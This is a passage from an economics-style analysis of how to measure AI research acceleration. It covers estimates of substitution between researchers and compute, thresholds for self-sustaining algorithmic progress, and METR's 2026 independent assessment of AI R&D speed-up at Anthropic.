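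The wage part of the index is also hard to measure, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares. Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary was 40% of total pay and argued that the figure doesn't matter as long as it is constant. The proportion has probably changed at Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-based pay expense rose 7.7x, from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Staff grew between 2.5x and 2.9x in the year to September 2026, so the expense per employee roughly tripled. Some of the increase may have paid for more experienced people, which would be growth in labour, but Anthropic's shares also rose sharply in value, which would be a rise in the price of labour. The total expense doesn't separate the two.

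Accounting rules also affect when share pay appears in a company's accounts. Anthropic gives staff restricted stock units, which become shares only if staff stay long enough and the company lists. By the end of June 2026 it had recorded no expense for them. Had it listed that day, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once, mostly for work already done. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports revenue and operating losses that imply operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year. An analyst who deflated total spending without removing the charge would find a surge in research effort in the quarter of the listing, followed by a fall.

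Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their yearly R&D spending together with a price index they construct themselves. A laboratory knows what it paid for the same grade of researcher and the same type of chip in consecutive years, while outsiders mostly have to guess.

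## Estimating whether researchers and compute can replace each other

The running example gives research labour a fixed weight of one third and research compute a fixed weight of two thirds. At a real laboratory, these weights would stay constant only if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, were 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. When σ is 1, each input keeps its share of the budget as relative prices change. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and compute's share grows as it gets cheaper relative to researchers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute's share shrinks.

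### How σ changes the weights

If a laboratory minimises its costs and σ is constant, the shares follow this rule:

change in ln(compute's share ÷ labour's share) = (σ − 1)/σ × change in ln(compute per researcher)

In the running example, compute per researcher grows 1.5x a year, or 7.6x in five years. Compute's weight starts at two thirds, and the table gives its value after five years. The third column gives the gain in research productivity that an analyst with the right weights would find in the following year, if algorithms still improve 3x a year and the return to research is 1. The last column gives the most that research effort could rise if the number of researchers grew without limit while research compute stayed at its starting level.

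| σ | Compute's weight after five years | Research productivity | Limit on research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 87% | up 5% | none |
| 1 | 67% | up 14% | none |
| 0.89 | 61% | up 17% | 27x |
| 0.5 | 21% | up 38% | 1.5x |

An analyst who knew the cost shares in every year would not need σ, because the shares would already reflect it. In practice, analysts use one year's share or one taken from elsewhere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of 0.67, based on a guess at its share of research spending. They put yearly growth at OpenAI at 1.3 log points for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic progress. These growth rates imply a return to research of about 0.95 with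 their weight and 1.12 with the labour weight of 0.7.

σ matters most when AI systems do the research, because they could multiply labour many times over while compute barely grows. If σ is 1 and compute is fixed, only labour's third of the return to research counts. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts their estimated returns threefold, to below 1, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating without more compute. If σ is above 1, the full return eventually counts. If σ is below 1, research effort runs into the limit in the table. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then keep accelerating only if discoveries made further progress so much easier that even a fixed human staff would produce an acceleration, which they find fairly implausible.

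Before their paper, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quoted Epoch AI as saying "there's no good estimate of this key parameter". Epoch AI had instead relied on evidence from other industries.

### One dataset and two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how the four laboratories in their headcount series divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Their regressions use 27 firm-years, although the periods they list for each company add up to 25. They assume that the laboratories minimised costs and that AI systems did no research before 2025. With w for the wage and p for the price of a unit of compute, the first version is:

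ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect σ. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

The second version allows for the growing size of the models that researchers are trying to improve. An experiment near the frontier needs more compute each year, so the input that matters is the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to E ÷ T. The equation gains a term:

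ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

This time the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, the inputs would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Invented growth rates show how one dataset can give both answers. Suppose a laboratory's training compute grows 6x a year, its research compute grows at the same rate, and its staff grows 1.5x. Compute per researcher then grows 4x, or 1.39 log points. If the wage rises by 0.54 log points a year relative to the price of compute, the first version gives:

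1.39 ÷ 0.54 = 2.6

In the second version, a frontier experiment needs 6x as much compute each year. The price of an experiment therefore rises by 1.79 − 0.54 = 1.25 log points relative to the wage, while the number of experiments per researcher falls by 0.41. This gives a σ of 0.41 ÷ 1.25, or 0.32. The laboratory behaves identically in both versions, but research appears to get cheaper in the first and more expensive in the second.

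### When the same figure is on both sides

Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year. The fraction comes from OpenAI's split of its 2024 spending, but they applied it to the compute used to train released models. If Epoch AI is right in estimating that final runs took under 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, Whitfill and Wu's figure for research compute is about 28 times too low.

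A constant error of that kind doesn't affect σ. But if the true ratio of research to training compute rose by 20% a year, recorded growth in compute per researcher would be too low by 0.18 log points a year. With the invented growth rates, the first estimate would be too low by 0.18 ÷ 0.54, or 0.34.

The fixed fraction does more damage in the second version, because training compute is then on both sides of the equation. Replacing ln(E) with ln(T) − ln(3) and subtracting ln(T) from both sides leaves:

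−ln(L) = σ × ln(w/p) − σ × ln(T) + constant

Research compute drops out of the equation, so the estimate of −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was about 1% higher when researchers were 10% more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version "could be badly wrong", because the fixed fraction implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

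The equation also implies that the two coefficients on the right should be equal and opposite, which can be tested. This is equivalent to the coefficients in the original equation adding up to 1. Whitfill and Wu took σ from the price coefficient alone, and their tables don't give the coefficient on training compute.

Random error in training compute could push this estimate to zero or below. Part of the effect of training compute then passes to the price term, because the two rise together. If the second version is correct and research compute really is a fixed fraction of training compute, then in large samples:

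estimated σ = σ × [1 − (1 − λ) × d]

Here d is the number of log points by which training compute rises for each log point of ln(w/p), and λ is the reliability ratio of training compute after removing what ln(w/p) predicts. In the invented example, d is 1.79 ÷ 0.54, or 3.3. If λ is 0.7, the estimate is zero whatever the true σ is, and if λ is lower, the estimate is negative. A λ of 0.7 is quite possible. If errors in training compute are as large as Epoch AI's "Confident" label allows, λ is 0.7 when training compute typically departs from its usual relation to prices by a factor of 2.8. Whitfill and Wu also carry forward the previous year's figure when a company released no major model, which adds more error.

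Headcount causes a different problem. In about half of the firm-years, most of them DeepMind's, Whitfill and Wu calculated the wage by dividing total spending on staff by headcount. Let u be the error in recorded ln(L). It enters both sides with the same sign:

recorded ln(E/L) = true ln(E/L) − u

recorded ln(w/p) = true ln(w/p) − u

A year in which headcount is too high therefore has too little compute per researcher and too low a wage, as if the laboratory had responded one for one to a price change. Economists call this division bias. The regression gives a weighted average of the true σ and 1:

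estimated σ = λ × σ + (1 − λ) × 1

λ is now the reliability ratio of ln(w/p), after removing what training compute predicts if the regression includes it. With λ at 0.8, an estimate of 2.58 implies a true σ of 2.98, and an estimate of −0.10 implies −0.38. Division bias therefore can't explain why the two versions disagree. If anything, it makes them look more alike than they are.

In the other firm-years, the wage doesn't depend on headcount. Errors in those wages affect only the right-hand side of the regression, so they shrink the estimate of σ towards zero.

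Replacing the one-third rule with spending data would improve the estimate of research compute. But research compute would then be spending divided by the price of compute, p, which is also in the relative price. Errors in p would therefore bias the estimate of σ towards 1, just as errors in headcount do.

### How well the estimates hold up

The table gives Whitfill and Wu's results, with standard errors in brackets.

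| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ, first version | σ, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute price calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

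Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the second version, but in the first version the new compute price lowers σ from well above 1 to just below it. The estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. All six rows use the one-third rule. DeepMind, whose wage data Whitfill and Wu consider the best, is also the company most exposed to division bias.

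The note to the table doesn't say how they changed the compute price, but an adjustment for better algorithms would have about the right effect. If algorithms improve 2.7x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an experiment gets cheaper by an extra 0.99 log points a year. In the invented example, σ becomes:

1.39 ÷ (0.54 + 0.99) = 0.91

But a similar adjustment should also apply to the quantity of compute. If better algorithms let each unit of research compute do more, the laboratory has more effective compute per researcher and pays less for each effective unit. With both adjustments, σ is (1.39 + 0.99) ÷ 1.53, or about 1.6, and the inputs are substitutes again. If Whitfill and Wu adjusted only the price, their 0.89 is too low. Whether σ is 0.89 or 1 has little effect on past attributions, as the first table shows, but it determines whether research effort has a limit when compute is fixed.

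Whitfill and Wu also give larger Monte Carlo standard errors, 0.66 for the first main estimate and 0.42 for the second. They added random noise to each variable, in amounts based on their own judgement of its uncertainty, and re-estimated σ many times, so these errors reflect rough data as well as the small sample. But because the noise in each variable was independent, the simulations can't represent a headcount error that affects both sides of the equation. They also can't represent a drifting ratio of research to training compute or the wrong choice of equation. Even with the larger standard errors, the two 95% intervals don't overlap, since the first starts at about 1.3 and the second ends at about 0.7. This shows that the simulations miss much of the uncertainty.

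The last row of the table addresses the separate possibility that something unobserved raises both pay and compute use. If researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, for example, laboratories will pay them more and give them more chips, and the estimate of σ will be too high. Whitfill and Wu therefore predicted ln(w/p) from the general wage for skilled workers in each company's location and estimated σ using only the predicted part. Because local wages don't depend on a laboratory's headcount, this should also remove division bias. In the first version, σ does move further from 1, from 2.58 to 2.77, but by less than one standard error.

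An instrument can't correct for the one-third rule, though, and this one is valid only if local wages affect compute per researcher solely through relative prices. Whitfill and Wu argue that local wages are unlikely to change a company's production methods quickly. But their data cover eleven years in which wages and training compute both rose, and the regressions don't include the date.

Whitfill and Wu have another reason to doubt the first version: adding training compute to the regression lowered σ from 2.58 to −0.10, when it shouldn't have changed σ if that version were right. The one-third rule weakens this argument, because a laboratory's recorded research compute rises by the same proportion when it trains an unusually large model. Training compute would therefore help to predict compute per researcher even if the first version were true.

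Model fit may not settle which measure of research input to use either. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for estimating the returns to research, reports that often no measure significantly improves a model's fit to the data.

Whitfill and Wu's cautions include unreliable data, a sample of only four companies, and a formula that assumes σ is constant. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive" and say it remains unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility of strong complementarity but leaves experimental compute out of its model.

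### Assigning staff and compute at random

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Like the experiments Whitfill proposes for measuring algorithmic progress, this would remove selection and most recording errors, and it wouldn't require data on wages or prices. The experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose two cheaper substitutes. One is to use AI agents in place of some of the human labour. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

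The managers' answers would be enough to estimate σ. In the model Whitfill and Wu use, σ is 1 if the first two gains multiplied together equal the third. If the product is smaller than the third gain, the inputs are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes. The table assumes that doubling both inputs doubles progress and that compute has a weight of two thirds.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Product of the two | Ten times the researchers |
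|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.30x | 1.64x | 2.13x | 3.2x |
| 1 | 1.26x | 1.59x | 2.00x | 2.2x |
| 0.5 | 1.20x | 1.50x | 1.80x | 1.4x |

Few managers could tell a gain of 1.30x from one of 1.20x, so asking them about doubling the number of researchers would reveal little. The possible answers differ much more for a tenfold increase. No laboratory can hire that many people for a trial, but it could supply that much labour with AI agents. The trial would then measure how well AI agents and compute replace each other, and the result might differ for human researchers.

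Ho and Whitfill also propose randomising researchers' compute budgets, but point out that few organisations can run tests at frontier scale and that analysts could still interpret good data with the wrong model. A laboratory could help analysts choose the right model by also randomising the size of the AI system each team has to improve. If teams with larger systems need proportionally more compute to make the same progress, the second version of the regression is closer to the truth.

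Results for teams may not apply to a whole laboratory. A team with little compute can borrow ideas that colleagues with more compute have already tested, so a trial would probably overstate how well researchers could replace compute if the whole laboratory ran short of it.

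## Crediting unexplained progress to AI assistance

Analysts usually look for the effect of AI assistance in the growth that training compute and research effort don't explain. In the running example, effective compute grows by 2.485 log points a year, of which training compute explains 1.386 and research effort explains 0.96. An analyst might credit the remaining 0.14 to AI systems that help with research.

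The remaining 0.14 log points are under 6% of the growth they came from, so small errors anywhere in the calculation can erase or multiply them. If training compute had grown 4.6x instead of 4x, nothing would remain. If algorithms had improved 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess for all training, 1.34 log points would remain, and AI would seem to have made research 3.8 times as productive in a single year.

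### Whether to count AI agents as an input

The meaning of the residual depends on how the analyst treats research inference compute (K), the compute that AI agents use. If K counts as part of research effort, with its own cost share like staff and experiments, the subtraction already accounts for AI assistance and the residual has other causes. If the analyst leaves K out, the residual includes AI assistance along with better data, miscounted researchers and every other omission. The same laboratory in the same year can therefore show a large AI contribution in its residual or none, so a residual near zero doesn't show that AI didn't help.

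The choice made little difference while laboratories ran few agents. It began to matter at OpenAI, which reports that the share of its research compute used for coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this figure from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) but don't give the share before or after the increase. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The table shows three possibilities, with compute weighted at two thirds of the research budget.

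| Agents' share of research compute, start | Six months later | Growth in research effort missed by counting only experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.46 |

The 100-fold rise is consistent with either a negligible error or one three times as large as the 0.14. The error arises only when an analyst counts just the compute used for experiments, because a laboratory's total research compute already includes what the agents use.

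Measuring K in compute misses improvements in the models, since a chip running this year's model does more useful research than the same chip running last year's. Headcount has the same flaw. Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is capability and γ is the value of better models relative to more compute. With capability measured on the ECI, they estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3, but warn that the estimate combines two older studies of different tasks. Each extra ECI point raises research effort by γ × S(K), where S(K) is the agents' share of the research budget.

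Suppose agents take 5% of the budget. In the running example, the ECI rises 6.5 × 2.485 = 16 points a year, so better models add 0.12 to 0.24 log points to research effort, about as much as the 0.14 in the residual. An analyst who counts the agents' compute but ignores the improvement in the models would still find AI assistance in the residual, while one who adjusts for both might find none or a negative number.

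The formula can also be used to check larger claims. For one ECI point to raise research effort by 9%, agents would have to account for 29% to 58% of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low. Either laboratories were spending far too little on agents, which would fit the 100-fold rise, or the 9% figure is too high.

### The 15% threshold

The 9% comes from their attempt to answer a question about the future, which is whether AI progress would keep speeding up if staff and compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models raise research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates without outside help if each trip round the loop returns more than it started with:

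return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log point of algorithmic progress > 1

The calibration sets the return to research at 1. For the last term, it uses the 6.5 ECI points gained per log point of training compute. This assumes that a log point of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same, which would be false if progress depends on scale. With these values, the gain per ECI point must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

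To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so they assume 3.7 Sonnet gave no gain. In the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Opus 4.8 and 3.7 Sonnet are 16 ECI points apart, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

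They say 4x is very likely an overestimate. The figure also applies only to people's work, not to research effort as a whole. If labour is a third of research effort, making it 4 times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or about 3% per point.

The threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure, so the table recalculates it for other growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues list 2.5x for pre-training at frontier scale and 10x for all of training. Effort growth of 5x is high but conceivable, since Anthropic's spending on R&D compute grew at least 4.9x in a year.

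| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of research effort | Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.00 | 15.4% |
| 2.5x | 3x | 0.83 | 18.4% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.10 | 7.3% |
| 3x | 5x | 0.68 | 22.5% |
| 10x | 5x | 1.43 | 10.8% |

The 9% exceeds the threshold only in the row with 10x algorithmic progress and 3x effort. If effort grows 3x, it exceeds the threshold once algorithms improve faster than about 7x a year, well inside Ho's 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

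That passing row combines numbers that don't fit together, though. At 6.5 ECI points per log point, algorithms improving 10x a year would add 15 points by themselves. Epoch AI puts the entire ECI trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, so growing training compute would have contributed nothing. Multiplying the return to research by 6.5 gives the yearly ECI gain from algorithms divided by the growth of research effort, so the threshold has a simpler form:

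threshold = growth of research effort ÷ ECI points per year from algorithms

If algorithms improve 10x a year while training compute grows 4x, algorithms get 62% of the credit, or 9.3 of the 15 points. The threshold is then 1.10 ÷ 9.3, or about 12%, so the 9% falls short. The 9% would meet the threshold only if algorithms contributed nearly 13 of the 15 points. Errors in measuring training compute change the split between compute and algorithms, and therefore the threshold.

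Dividing g(A) by g(R) also gives the return to research only while algorithmic progress runs at a steady pace, which economists call balanced growth. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues:

yearly change in ln g(A) = b × [return × g(R) − g(A)]

Here b measures how quickly further progress gets harder as algorithms improve. Suppose b is 1, algorithms and research effort both grow 3x a year on average, and the pace of algorithmic progress doubles during the year. The true return is then (1.10 + 0.69) ÷ 1.10 = 1.63 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 9.4%. The ratio an analyst uses to test for acceleration is therefore correct only if progress is not accelerating.

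The inputs also come from different years. The 3x for algorithms is based on models from 2012 to 2023, the staff figures cover 2022 to 2025, and the productivity gain runs from early 2025 into 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance institute GovAI, divides growth in the efficiency of running AI models (0.92 log points a year) by growth in research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. A value above 1 allows a self-sustaining acceleration if AI also learns new research tasks fast enough. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch in his data, since the staff data begin in late 2022 and his main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

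Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out experiments. If research compute growing 3x a year made up two thirds of research effort, his ratio would be 0.90 and the acceleration would die out. Instead of relying on the central value, he simulated the model with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and the acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of draws. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 11% for the growth of research staff.

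### Progress since 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, which implies roughly 8 points a year in the earlier period and 15 in the later one. If 6.5 points correspond to a factor of e (about 2.7) in effective compute, then effective compute grew 3.4x a year before April 2024 and 10x a year after. If training compute grew 4x a year throughout, algorithmic progress was 0.84x a year in the earlier period and 2.5x a year in the later one.

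The result for the earlier period implies that algorithms got worse, which is not credible. Either training compute grew more slowly than 4x for the models in the index, or the 6.5 doesn't apply to them. The apparent threefold jump in algorithmic progress is therefore measured against a baseline that must be wrong.

AI assistance is a poor explanation for the break, which came about ten months before Claude Code was available. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits constant-growth and accelerating-growth curves to four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts data not used in the fit. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributes to reasoning models instead. These models improve partly by using more compute to answer each question, so an analyst who subtracts only training compute would count that part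 of the gain as algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute as scarce since 2024, when capability growth sped up. For faster compute growth to explain the whole ECI acceleration, training compute would have had to grow about 12x a year instead of 4x. An analyst who assumed 4x would then underestimate compute by a factor of nine after two years. Epoch AI's "Likely" label allows an error that large for a single model, but this explanation would require the recorded compute of most leading models to be too low.

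Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises the same doubt about a more recent jump in AI systems' performance on long tasks. He calls the jump a single data point that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training compute might explain. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. He also considers evidence that doesn't require compute records. If algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, each chip would be worth more and compute prices should rise. He thinks prices might be starting to do so.

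### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic asks whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. In August 2026 it answered publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

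Neither of two later system cards reports a doubling. The Claude Opus 5.5 card gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The later Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which METR used to measure capability, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving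 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR had data on the inputs, which outside analysts lack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which answers Todd's doubt in Anthropic's case. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, it raised the rate of progress from 1x to about 1.7x. At that share, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25x before AI alone had doubled the rate. METR's interval includes 2.25x, so it is unclear whether AI has done so. Ajeya Cotra of METR disagrees, and thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic already seems to have crossed the "dramatic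 acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

An outsider can try the same split with public figures, using the running example as the old pace and assuming training compute keeps growing 4x a year. Anthropic's staff recently grew 2.7x a year and its spending on R&D compute at least 4.9x, so research effort grows by 1.39 log points instead of 0.96. The table shows how much of the extra algorithmic progress this faster growth in research effort explains if the return to research is 1.

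| Speed of capability growth compared with before | Algorithmic progress per year | Explained by staff and research compute | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 6x | 57% | 43% |
| 1.4x | 8x | 43% | 57% |
| 1.9x | 28x | 19% | 81% |
| 2.8x | 263x | 10% | 90% |

Because training compute doesn't speed up, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration, so a 1.9x rise in the pace of capability requires a threefold rise in the pace of algorithmic progress. The 81% left over is close to METR's 80% only by coincidence, because the old pace comes from an invented example. That 81% would also include the other factors that METR thinks probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so not all of it can be credited to AI.

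The choice of row matters more than any of the input figures. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method, and is 1.4x when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like acceleration. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest.

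Much of the acceleration appears only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. Thezvi accepts that, with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Including unreleased models gives a more current picture but can distort the trend. Suppose progress is steady and each model finishes training three months before its release, but an analyst dates older models by release and the newest by the end of training. Fifteen months of progress would then appear to have taken twelve, a false acceleration of 1.25x.

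There are also reasons to think the acceleration is real and may continue. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, though METR isn't confident in this view and changed it several times. METR added that automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. thezvi finds the results unsurprising and thinks earlier forecasts were too low, including one from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

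Readers can't settle these disagreements from the report, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact it, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI is speeding up research but that it is hard to say how much. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

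### Measuring the help directly

Researchers can also measure how much faster people work with AI, which requires no data series on compute or headcount. But converting that speedup into an estimate of how much AI progress speeds up requires knowing labour's share of research effort. The table shows this conversion for the running example, assuming that AI makes human work more productive, that experiments and training compute grow as before, and that doubling research effort doubles the speed at which algorithms improve.

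| Productivity gain of researchers | Capability growth, labour's share one third | Capability growth, labour's share two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.05x as fast | 1.11x as fast |
| 2x | 1.11x | 1.26x |
| 4x | 1.26x | 1.67x |
| 12x | 1.57x | 2.88x |

Researchers would have to be about 28 times as productive to produce a 1.9x acceleration if labour's share is one third, but only 5.3 times as productive if it is two thirds. The direct method therefore avoids the worst errors in the compute data but still depends on labour's share, which nobody has measured well.

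The top two rows match METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, who put their own gains at 1.4x to 2x. The third is the figure from the Mythos Preview card. The fourth comes from informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack. In October, staff using the company's most capable unreleased model said they were on average about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

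In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people are poor at estimating gains from AI assistance. A 2025 trial measured the work of experienced open-source developers directly and found that AI made them slower.

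Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before, but others at METR disagree.

The argument depends on what else researchers do. Suppose coding once took half of their time, and each result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then only double their output of useful code, because the other work would take as long as before. It could raise output 8x only if coding had taken seven eighths of their time. Researchers must therefore have moved towards projects that need more code, or much of the extra code is of little use. In the replies to Kwa on the forum LessWrong, one commenter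 described something like the second case, with a team that tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Companies have also begun to publish measures of automation. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals. Even if people spent no time on that 26%, they would get through only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. With labour at a third of research effort, effort would rise by 11%. The actual saving is smaller because Claude works under supervision. *Research acceleration*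 reports that OpenAI has, by its own measurements, met its goal of an automated research intern, but estimating the effect on research effort would require knowing how much work the system does.

Tests of AI systems doing research themselves give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that spending 100 times as much on agents may bring far less than 100 times the benefit. By contrast, when Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

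The productivity table omits gains from AI systems that make chips do more work, so AI assistance can add to research compute as well as to labour. In a post on the efficiency of GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that its Sol model made several such improvements autonomously. Compute probably has the larger weight in research effort, so a modest gain in chip efficiency could matter as much as a large gain in coding speed. If such tools made experiments 1.5 times as efficient, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.3, the same as if researchers became 2.25 times as productive.

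### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues give AI companies a wish list of data. The table pairs some of the items with the errors they would reduce.

| Figures to publish | What they would correct |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | The algorithmic residual |
| Algorithmic efficiency measured at several training scales | The assumption that algorithms and compute are interchangeable |
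| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth of research labour |
| Yearly spending on experiments, data and AI agents | Cost shares, and whether the accounts already deduct AI assistance |
| Share of technical advances that AI systems produced | The assumption that the residual is AI |
| Trials that measure the productivity gain from a more capable model | The 9% per ECI point |

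Most studies compare people with and without AI, but the last item would require comparing people who use successive models, because the threshold depends on the gain from one more ECI point. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams its newest model for a month while the others keep the previous one. Anthropic releases models often enough to repeat such a trial several times a year, which would also show whether the gain per point is rising, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

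For staff surveys, Epoch AI proposes a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Companies could ask researchers how much AI helps with each task, or sort logs of AI use into categories such as writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next. Shared categories would make figures from different companies comparable, and Anthropic's 378 categories could be a starting point if the company published them.

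McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. But some of the missing information is about how companies allocate compute, not their methods. According to Globaia, Anthropic cancelled a review of its compute split between capabilities and safety work, and METR had not yet drawn any conclusions from it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

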